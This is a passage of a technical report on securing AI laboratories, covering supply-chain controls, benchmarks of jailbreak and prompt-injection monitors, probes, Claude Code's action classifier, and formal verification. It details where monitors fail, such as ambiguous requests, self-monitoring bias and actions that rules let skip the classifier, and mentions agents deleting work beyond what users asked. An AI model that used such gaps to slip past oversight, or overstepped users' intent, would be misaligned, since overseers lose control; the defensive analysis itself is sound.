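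A reproducible build lets anyone compile the published source code and get exactly the file that the maintainers distribute. If the two files differ, someone may have tampered with the release. Comparing them would have exposed the LiteLLM malware, which was in the package but not in the source code. It would have helped less against ChainDrop, whose attackers put their files in the source repository before making a release. With xz, part of the backdoor was only in the release archive, so a comparison with the repository could have revealed it. But archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, and reviewers were used to such differences.

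A component inventory lists every package and version in a system. It shortens the search for affected programs after an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. When Log4Shell became public, many companies spent days finding out which of their programs contained Log4j. Cisco Talos cautions that some libraries are so deeply embedded that a complete list may be hard to produce. A laboratory's inventory has to cover container images, caches and the tools on developers' computers to be useful, since those computers are where the malware arrived at OpenAI and Mistral.

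The next table shows whether each control would have kept the flaw or malware out of a laboratory that was using it properly.

| Control | LiteLLM | ChainDrop | xz Utils | Log4Shell | Terrarium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lock file with hashes | Until the next update | Until the next update | Until the next update | No | No |
| Three-day delay | Yes | Probably | No | No | No |
| Signature and provenance checks | Yes, if the project published them | No | No | No | No |
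| Reproducible build | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Not using the component | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the first four controls helps with Log4Shell or Terrarium, because the maintainers published the vulnerable code themselves. These two cases need quick patches, or a replacement when patches stop. Credential handling reduces the damage in the other three cases, for example if a laboratory installs and tests packages in an isolated environment that holds no keys.

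### Dependencies in custom code

A custom safeguard would avoid supply-chain attacks only if the laboratory wrote all of its code, which almost never happens. A custom proxy of 500 lines usually imports libraries for network connections, encryption and reading data formats, which may import more, so it can easily depend on dozens of packages. *Original Sin of npm* examined over a million packages and found that 21.6% had at least one known vulnerability in their dependency network.

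A laboratory comparing a mature proxy with a custom one should list the dependencies of both. The custom proxy may well have fewer, but the laboratory has to keep track of them itself, while the maintainers of a well-run project do much of that work for all their users. If both proxies use the same networking library, choosing one over the other doesn't reduce the risk from a malicious release of that library.

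Cutting dependencies is often easier than replacing a whole component. LiteLLM was unaffected by the May attack on Mistral's Python package because it doesn't use that package. It sends requests to Mistral's service through a general-purpose networking library that it already uses for other providers, according to its *Security Update*. A few lines of custom code do the same job, so LiteLLM doesn't have to trust the people and computers that publish the package.

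This works when a laboratory needs only a small part of what a package does, such as sending a request to a web service. It is a bad choice for encryption, because home-made cryptography has a poor record.

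## Choosing monitors when no mature component exists

To judge whether an agent's next action is acceptable, a laboratory has no tool as mature as the encryption libraries that outsiders have attacked for decades. Companies sell and publish safety classifiers, but most are only a few years old, and a monitor is unlikely to mature the way a hypervisor does.

### Why a monitor's record expires

A monitor has to detect harmful behaviour, which changes with the model it watches, whereas a hypervisor's task is the same whether it isolates an old web server or a new AI agent. Anthropic's engineers observe that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions. An unchanged monitor that did well on last year's model may therefore do worse on this year's.

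Developers also replace the monitor itself every few months. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation of the classifiers that guard Anthropic's chat models. During that work, the researchers switched the model they fine-tune from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5. A new base model replaces every parameter, so the monitor's answer to any input may change. After a kernel patch, by contrast, engineers can still use earlier evidence about the code that the patch left unchanged.

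Newer versions of a general model aren't always better at catching attacks. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared successive versions of several general models on detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% of the harmful ones and GPT-5.4 detected 86.4%, so a laboratory that upgraded would have missed over 40% more of them. GPT-5.4 did raise fewer false alarms, flagging 12.5% of harmless prompts compared with 15.9% for GPT-5.2.

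Even a targeted repair can have side effects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo Research attacked the classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Software patches can break things too, but engineers can usually read the code to see what a patch affects.

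A laboratory can reuse its tests when it replaces a monitor. It can keep its written policy, incident records and labelled examples, and test every new monitor on them. It can also run a new monitor on real traffic without acting on the results, as Cunningham and colleagues did before reporting how often theirs would refuse a request. The test set needs new examples whenever the monitored model changes, but it grows with each incident, whereas a new monitor starts without a track record.

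### Four kinds of monitor

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists content filters, prompted language models, custom-trained classifiers and probes among its members' methods. A laboratory therefore has roughly four options. It can prompt a general-purpose model for a verdict, adopt a safety classifier that another organisation has trained, train its own classifier on examples it has labelled, or use a probe. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

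| Monitor | What the laboratory needs | What it must redo when the watched model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted general-purpose model | A written policy and access to a model | Test again, and perhaps rewrite the instructions |
| Off-the-shelf safety classifier | A product that covers the threat | Test again, and wait for the vendor if results get worse |
| Classifier trained by the laboratory | Thousands of labelled examples, and the means to train and run a model | Add examples of new behaviour, retrain and test again |
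| Probe | Labelled examples, and access to the activations while the model runs | Collect new activations, retrain and test again |

All four also need a labelled test set. A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Developers can raise almost any monitor's detection rate by accepting more false alarms, so neither rate means much without the other.

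### General models against specialised products

*BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposed a benchmark that would test monitors on unfamiliar kinds of failure as well as known ones. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) used BELLS to compare six general models with five specialised products. They wrote or collected 990 direct prompts, ranging from benign to harmful, and made more than 5,000 disguised versions. They tested the general models just by asking them whether each prompt was harmful.

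GPT-4 did best, detecting about 87% of harmful prompts, direct or disguised, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless ones. The best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, detected 86% of the direct prompts and 80% of the disguised ones, but flagged 19% of harmless prompts. NeMo was itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with more elaborate instructions. Another product, LLM Guard, caught about 80% of the disguised prompts and almost none of the direct ones. (The main results table appears to have the headings for direct and disguised prompts the wrong way round, judging by the study's breakdown of direct prompts by type of harm.)

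Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that a monitor needs general ability more than specialised training. But the specialised products did worse partly because of what they were built for. Meta's Prompt Guard is designed to detect signs of an attack, so its failure to flag a plainly worded harmful question is weak evidence of how well it does that job.

BELLS-O, the 2026 successor, covered 33 systems, including newer products, and mostly tested each specialised one only on the task it was designed for. On content moderation (recognising harmful requests and answers), general models no longer had an advantage. The table shows some of the leading systems, with their delay and cost when handling one prompt at a time.

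| Task and system | Type | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Delay | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: Qwen3Guard | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| Harmful requests: gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| Harmful answers: Qwen3Guard | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.09 |
| Harmful answers: GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.95 |
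| Jailbreaks: Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Prompt injection: PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $0.02 |

Speed is the main reason to prefer a specialised product for content moderation. A delay of 1.12 seconds is tolerable once per conversation, but repeated for each of an agent's 300 actions, it would add more than five minutes to a task. The product's cost depends mostly on how the laboratory runs it, since processing many requests together cut Qwen3Guard's cost to $0.004 per 1,000 requests.

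General models still did better on jailbreaks. Lakera Guard detected the most jailbreaks, but it also flagged four in five harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. The median false-alarm rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general models. Specialised detectors did better on prompt injection, where no general model detected more than 69.2%. That comparison is unfair to the general models because the researchers asked them to look for harm, not injected instructions.

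The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. The test of harmful requests contained 300 harmless prompts, so by the rule of three, zero false alarms is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 1%. Waibl and colleagues ran this test five times, but repeating the same prompts adds little evidence about new ones. They also left out borderline requests, on which monitors make more mistakes.

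A test can accidentally favour a monitor. In one early result, a small model from Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system, and the researchers noticed that another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After they had those prompts paraphrased, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other scores barely changed. A laboratory that uses one model to write its test cases and a related one as its monitor could overestimate the monitor in the same way.

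Neither benchmark covers agents carrying out tasks. Both studies also left out the classifiers that AI companies train for their own use, because outsiders can't run them. Most evidence about those classifiers comes from the companies.

### Classifiers that laboratories train

Within a year, Anthropic's classifiers needed much less compute. The first generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations. Cunningham and colleagues then built a more accurate classifier that reads each answer together with the request, but it used about 50% more compute than the first generation. They cut that compute by a factor of more than 40, mainly by running a small first check on all traffic and sending only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. If the overheads are comparable, the final system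 adds roughly 1% to the model's compute. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

Training a classifier takes labelled examples, which are scarce for new threats. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested whether examples of one threat help with another. They trained open models to recognise users who wanted help with cyberattacks, then asked the models whether an AI agent had done anything dangerous. This gave 75% of the improvement they got by training directly on agents' transcripts. When they had a few transcripts, adding cyberattack examples still helped, at ratios of up to 14 examples per transcript.

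Training also made the models harder to redirect. Before one model was trained to flag harmful conversations, it could correctly identify whether the user was French. When the researchers asked it to do so after the training, it kept flagging harmful conversations instead. Further training on general instructions largely fixed this. A laboratory that revises its policy can rewrite the instructions for any monitor, but it needs to check that a trained monitor follows them.

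### Probes

A probe needs very little extra computation because the watched model has already done most of the work. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes matched the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the size of the watched model, with almost no added computation.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with prompted Gemini models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted models. The overall error in the table is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

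| Monitor | Overall error | Missed in short prompts | Missed in conversations | Missed in very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.0% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Probe chosen by the researchers | 2.6% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% |
| Earlier attention probe | 3.5% | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.7% | 11.4% | 27.4% | 55.4% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.2% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% |

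The researchers did not train any of the three probes on very long prompts. The simple probe was tolerable on short prompts but missed nearly every attack in long ones, because it averaged a few harmful words with a large amount of harmless code. The chosen probe fixed that problem by using the highest score from any short stretch of text. However, the chosen probe still missed twice as many attacks spread over a conversation as Gemini 2.5 Flash. A laboratory therefore has to test a probe on inputs of the length and form that its agents produce.

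Kramár and colleagues got the best results by using a probe for the clear cases and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain ones. This combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlapped.

The most relevant test for agents is *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from records of agents at work, then tested it on 6,282 other records, half of them longer than about 19,000 tokens. Each monitor was calibrated to flag at most 5% of harmless records. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the best prompted model, Kimi K3.

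The comparison favoured the probe in some ways. Its training data came from the same sources as the test, while the general models had only a written policy and one call per passage. A language model labelled both the training and test passages, and the researchers excluded those it couldn't clearly label. The results are good evidence that training helps on the kinds of work it covers, but weaker evidence about new kinds.

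On single requests from another benchmark, the general models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. They also interrupted harmless work less often. In 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, though the general models judged whole sessions while the probe scored every token. The probe's threshold was the same one that flagged about 5% of harmless records in the main test, so a false-alarm rate measured on one kind of traffic doesn't carry over to another.

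The probe needed little computing power, but it still slowed the model. When it shared the four graphics processors that ran the model, output fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but a laboratory would have to pay for that processor.

### An action classifier at scale

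Anthropic's action classifier for Claude Code shows what such error rates mean in daily use. It is a prompted general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A quick first check gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the same model rereads the same material and reasons before deciding.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. The first check alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second check raised the classifier's miss rate to 17% and cut its false alarm rate to 0.4%.

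Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 83 of these and misses 17. It also stops 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000. The share of alarms that are real is

83 / (83 + 4,000) ≈ 2%

This share depends heavily on how common harmful actions are, which a laboratory seldom knows in advance.

| Harmful actions per million | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions stopped | Share of alarms that are real |
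|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 4,000 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |

If 100 in every million actions were harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, nearly 50 times lower, for half of the alarms to be real. To show that a monitor had reached that rate, a laboratory would have to test it on about 36,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

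Whether a 2% share of correct alarms is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spent a minute on each one, 4,083 alarms would take 68 hours, and the first check alone would have produced about 1,400 hours of work. Claude Code usually avoids this review work by telling the agent why it blocked the action and letting the agent try something safer. It involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The same classifier would be a poor basis for closing users' accounts, since 98% of its alarms would concern harmless actions.

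The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 cases. By a standard formula, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The choice of test matters even more, as the results for several versions of the classifier show.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic's improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
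| 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| 142 dangerous actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The last result comes from a stress test reported in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The testers gave Claude vague maintenance requests, such as cleaning up old files, and a language model labelled most of the outcomes. Claude Code approves certain kinds of action automatically, so some dangerous actions never reached the classifier. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach it.

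Vague requests are hard to monitor because it is hard to tell from them what the user has agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in its own data, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions and found no change that helped more than it hurt.

A monitor with these error rates can still be better than relying on people to approve commands. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval, and only 13.6% of them rejected it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users, but the gap is very large. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems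 themselves.

Another of Anthropic's results is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems. With the classifier on, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. But without any additional safeguards, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so the agents were already resisting almost every attack by themselves. To measure what a monitor adds, a laboratory has to give it harmful actions to catch.

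### When a custom monitor is justified

A prompted general-purpose model is a sensible starting point, because it needs no training data and engineers can replace it in a day. Its policy and test set remain useful if the laboratory later trains its own monitor. Building a custom monitor is justified when tests show that the simpler options fall short for a reason that a better prompt or product won't fix.

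One such reason is that when a laboratory keeps its model's parameters private, only that laboratory can read the model's activations, so nobody else can supply a probe for it. Anyone can supply one for an open-weight model, and Alfano and colleagues have published instructions for connecting their probe to two widely used programs for running models.

Activation monitors may be useful more because they take little extra compute than because they read activations from the original run. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the model's internal state from the original run, while others read its state when it processed a reworded or reformatted copy of the conversation.

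The researchers scored each monitor by the chance that it would rank a random changed answer above a random unchanged one. Monitors of the original run scored between 0.96 and 0.98, at most 0.014 more than the best of the others. The advantage was larger when rewording the prompt would have changed the model's behaviour. For most purposes, a laboratory that still had the model could apparently run such a monitor later on stored transcripts and lose little accuracy.

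A laboratory may also find that no product covers the threat. Safety classifiers mostly look for harmful content, but an action can be harmful even when the text is not. If a user asks a model to "clean up old branches" and it deletes a colleague's work, the deletion is harmful only because the user didn't ask for it. BELLS-O leaves out loss of control over AI, one of the risks in the EU's code of practice, because the researchers didn't consider it applicable to the systems they tested. Anthropic covered overeager actions by writing more than 20 blocking rules for a general model. Training a classifier makes sense if such rules still miss too much, or if heavy traffic makes a general model too expensive.

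The third case for building a monitor is when the available general model shares the blind spots of the model it would watch. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that models acting as their own monitors were up to five times as likely to approve an action when it appeared as their own previous turn. Anthropic's action classifier is itself a Claude model that monitors other Claude models. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. This removes one source of shared error, though the two models may still misjudge the same action.

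A laboratory can first try a general model from another developer, which is cheaper than fine-tuning a classifier from the monitored model. The fine-tuned classifier could also keep the monitored model's blind spots, since it starts from the same parameters. To check, the laboratory can collect actions that the agent wrongly considered acceptable and compare how many each candidate monitor catches.

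### Standard parts around the monitor

Only the part of a monitor that makes the judgement has to be new. Anthropic routes its agents' tool calls through proxies, where a monitor can read the results before the agent does. Anthropic also exports event logs in a standard format that companies' existing security software can read. An ordinary message queue can hold alarms until someone is free to review them, so that none are lost in a sudden burst.

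Access control reduces how much a monitor has to detect. If an agent's token gives it read-only access to a database, nobody needs a classifier to detect attempts to delete records. The Frontier Model Forum treats user verification and limits on permissions as a separate kind of safeguard, and a laboratory can enforce both with the login and permission systems it already uses.

Claude Code also relies on simple rules and version control. It lets agents read and search files without consulting the classifier, and lets them edit files inside the project because developers can review those changes in git. The classifier checks only the remaining actions, such as running commands, contacting outside services and changing files elsewhere. This saves time and money, but it makes the rules part of the safeguard, because the classifier never checks a dangerous action that they allow.

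## Building a custom part that needs less trust

Even a laboratory that reuses everything it can has to write its own egress rules, monitors and the code that connects them to standard software. It can't wait ten years for outsiders to find the flaws in that code, and most outsiders will never see it. It can gain some confidence sooner by writing less code, using a language that prevents common errors, proving that the program has certain properties, or searching it for flaws before release. It can also arrange its systems so that a flaw in the new code does limited damage.

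### Keeping the code small

Programmers have fewer places to make mistakes in a shorter program, and reviewers have less to read. Programs that isolate other software vary enormously in size.

| Program | Lines of code | Main language |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, version 6.4 | About 24 million | C |
| QEMU | Over 1.4 million | C |
| Firecracker | 50,000 | Rust |
| seL4, a minimal kernel for high-security systems | About 8,700 | C |

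The Linux figure comes from *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* (2024), which notes that any one machine uses only part of that code. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* gives the figures for QEMU and Firecracker. Firecracker is small because its developers left out most of QEMU's features, so a laboratory that needs one of the missing features has to use something larger.

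A program's own line count can also understate how much code has to be trusted. Firecracker depends on the host's Linux kernel, and the critical flaw found in Vercel's sandbox contest was in that kernel's networking code, not in Firecracker's 50,000 lines. A laboratory should therefore count all the code its new part relies on, including imported libraries.

Engineers can also remove code from mature components. *MultiK* (2019) describes a system that gives each application a Linux kernel cut down to the code that application uses. Of 72 known vulnerabilities in one version of Linux, 49 were absent from the researchers' compiled kernel before trimming, many because they were in optional modules. Trimming the kernel by function mitigated 20.3 of the other 23 on average, while coarser trimming by system call mitigated 17.

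A program fails if it needs something that an engineer has removed. Heavy trimming is therefore a poor fit for an agent's own sandbox, since nobody can predict which programs the agent will run. It suits a proxy or a monitor much better, because they do the same few things repeatedly.

### Memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java prevent most of the memory errors that C and C++ allow, some before the program runs and the rest while it runs.

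The best evidence comes from Android. Google (2022) reported that nobody had yet found a memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code, which was about 1.5 million lines long. Across all of Android, such vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, as developers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages. Google had also improved its testing of C and C++ code in those years, but it argued that this couldn't explain the whole decline because other projects with the same tools had seen no comparable change.

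By November 2025, Vander Stoep had counted about 5 million lines of Rust in Android and one memory-safety vulnerability in that code, which the Android team had fixed before release. That is 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. An estimate based on one vulnerability is imprecise, but even the 95% upper bound is only about 0.95 per million lines.

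Rust code is also young, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Suppose the code is two years old on average and its flaws last 1,501 days, the mean that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured. People would then have found only 38% of the flaws, and the upper bound on their density would rise to about 2.5 per million lines, still 400 times lower than the density in C and C++.

Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 flaws.

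Changing the language does much less to prevent other mistakes. In 2022, Android's security bulletins still listed about 20 vulnerabilities a month, roughly as many as before, so other kinds of flaw had replaced memory errors. Google considered most of these less severe. Memory-safety flaws made up 36% of that year's vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones. By 2024, their share of all Android vulnerabilities had fallen to 24%, from 76% in 2019, according to Google. But a safeguard with no memory errors can still let data out if one of its rules permits the wrong destination, whether it is written in Rust or C.

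Using Rust doesn't seem to slow Android's developers down. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Many of the engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but they may choose Rust for different kinds of work. A laboratory whose engineers don't know Rust would have to train them or use a memory-safe language they already know.

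Writing a new safeguard in Rust probably takes the least effort of the available improvements. At the flaw density of C and C++ used in the earlier comparison of size against age, 3,000 new lines would contain about three flaws. In Rust, the expected number of memory-safety flaws would be close to zero.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, including those nobody has tested. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. They then write a proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker verifies each step. Since the checker is small and many people have examined it, nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

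In 2009, seL4's developers completed a proof that their kernel's C code matches its specification exactly. The design and code had taken about 2.5 person-years. The proof took 20, or about half a working day for every line of C. (Some accounts give 11, leaving out 9 person-years of work on tools and methods that other projects could reuse.) In one stage, the developers found 160 bugs in the C code. Testing and other tools had caught only 16 of them. Adding one feature later affected less than 5% of the code, but re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year.

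AI has since made some proofs take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a collaboration with a company called Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers turned each library's existing fuzz tests into statements about all inputs, which Claude then proved.

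EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs guarantee the program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

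The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does, while most of Claude's proofs cover only the absence of crashes and memory errors. A proxy could meet that guarantee and still forward every request, whatever its destination.

The proofs also assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, a type that few servers use. The restriction to RISC-V may not last, since *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most servers. Both projects proved properties of the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

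A laboratory can make its own code easier to prove correct by limiting what the code does. A function that takes a request's details and returns yes or no, without using the network or remembering earlier requests, is far easier to prove correct than a complete proxy.

### What a proof leaves open

Some flaws are in code that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in the language Lean. Claude ran fuzzers on it for about 19 hours without being told that anyone had verified it. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the proved code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses, and a way to crash lean-zip through a file reader that nobody had tried to prove correct.

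Proofs also rest on assumptions about hardware and low-level code. *The Proof*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, lists about 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code among the parts the original proof didn't cover. The proof's secrecy guarantee also excludes timing, from which an attacker can sometimes infer data. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists correct hardware and assembly code as assumptions.

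A wrong specification is the most serious problem for a safeguard. Trustworthy Systems warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". A correct proof that Cowork's first proxy sent requests only to approved domains would not have prevented the approved-domain incident.

AI can write bad specifications as quickly as it writes proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a study of models that translate mathematics into formal statements. The original step deliberately made the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). One model's translation required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable.

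The same thing could happen with a proxy if its specification describes what happens to requests with valid tokens but defines "valid" so strictly that no request qualifies. The proof would then succeed without ruling out any behavior.

The model of the program may also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which AI-written models of real systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the actual code. Their company sells verification services, but the figures come from other researchers. Tolmach and Klaus also report that an engineer at Anthropic got 16 fixes by asking Claude to turn a toolkit for building agents into formal models. A laboratory can therefore benefit from writing a specification even if it never finishes a proof.

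Engineers can test a specification much as they test code. They can plant errors in the program and check whether the proof still succeeds, which would mean the specification is too weak. They can also compare the model's behaviour with the real program's. Anthropic's researchers similarly compared a new interpreter for part of the Python language with standard Python by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

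People still have to read the definitions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that verifying the mathematics of one of the company's papers took one to two times as long as writing the paper. Succinct's engineers found most of the problems in their definitions only after building a tool that made the definitions easier to review.

A label such as "formally verified" is of little use to a buyer. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells high-assurance software. The two companies are in open dispute, so neither account is neutral. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) recommends listing which properties have been proved and which parts readers still have to trust. A laboratory can ask its vendors for both lists and require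 them from its own engineers.

### Searching for flaws before release

A laboratory can also give AI models the source code and have them look for flaws before anyone else can. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost under $20 a run, and at that price a hundred runs on a small program would cost less than $2,000.

Checking the suspected flaws may cost more than searching for them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that by 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed only about 8% of the suspected flaws from Anthropic's scan of open-source software. A small program will produce a far shorter list, and the people who wrote it already know the code. At two hours per flaw, one engineer would need two and a half working weeks to check 50.

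A search can't rule out flaws the way a proof can, so the laboratory should repeat it after every significant change and whenever a much better model comes out. It should also use models from more than one developer.

A model that receives only the source code will mostly look for coding defects. To find specification errors, engineers have to tell the model what the rule is for, then ask it to find requests that the rule permits but should forbid, given that purpose. They can start this search before they have turned the written rule into code.

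### Placing custom code inside a mature boundary

None of these methods removes every flaw, so a laboratory also has to decide what an attacker would gain by taking over the new part. If a custom proxy runs directly on the host with administrator rights, the attacker could take control of the whole machine. If it runs in its own virtual machine with no stored keys, the attacker controls only the proxy's decisions, and the hypervisor still contains the attacker.

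Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) trace the designs of Firecracker and gVisor to two older principles: giving each part only the rights it needs, and splitting a program so that its riskiest work happens in a part with few rights. Laboratories can apply both to their own code without writing a new isolation boundary.

Android's one near-miss in Rust is a small example of this arrangement. The new code could write past the end of its memory, but Android's standard memory allocator made the flaw impossible to exploit by surrounding large blocks of memory with regions that programs can't access.

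However, the custom part shouldn't share a boundary with the agent the way Cowork's second proxy does. It is safer to use two virtual machines, one for the agent and one for the safeguard, and to let the agent's machine connect only to the safeguard's. This takes more memory and adds a small delay to each request.

The laboratory must also decide what happens when the custom part stops working. If traffic bypasses a crashed proxy, a simple bug becomes a security failure. If traffic stops instead, the agents can't work until someone repairs the proxy. The laboratory may end up weakening or removing a safeguard that stops too often, just as Anthropic relaxed Cowork's strict design because of start-up failures.

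### When two layers fail together

Laboratories often add a second layer of defence in case the first one fails. How much it helps depends on whether the two layers miss the same attacks. If each layer misses a share p of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

The table uses two layers that each miss 1% of attacks. A correlation of 0 means a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other no more likely, and a correlation of 1 means both layers always miss the same attacks.

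| Correlation | Attacks that pass both layers | Per million attacks | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 199 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1,090 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 3,070 | 69% |
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 | 0% |

If two layers each miss 1% of attacks, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures lets through about eleven times as many attacks as independent layers would. This happens when only a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both layers. The share of attacks that passes both is then 0.1% + (0.9%)², or about 0.11%. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would leave the total at about 0.1%, whereas three independent layers would let through only one attack in a million.

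A laboratory can look for strong correlation by testing the second layer on attacks that the first has missed. Out of 100 such attacks, the second layer should miss about one if the layers are independent and about 11 if their correlation is 0.1. This test takes much less work than proving that the layers are independent.

Layers don't become independent just because different people write them. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs.

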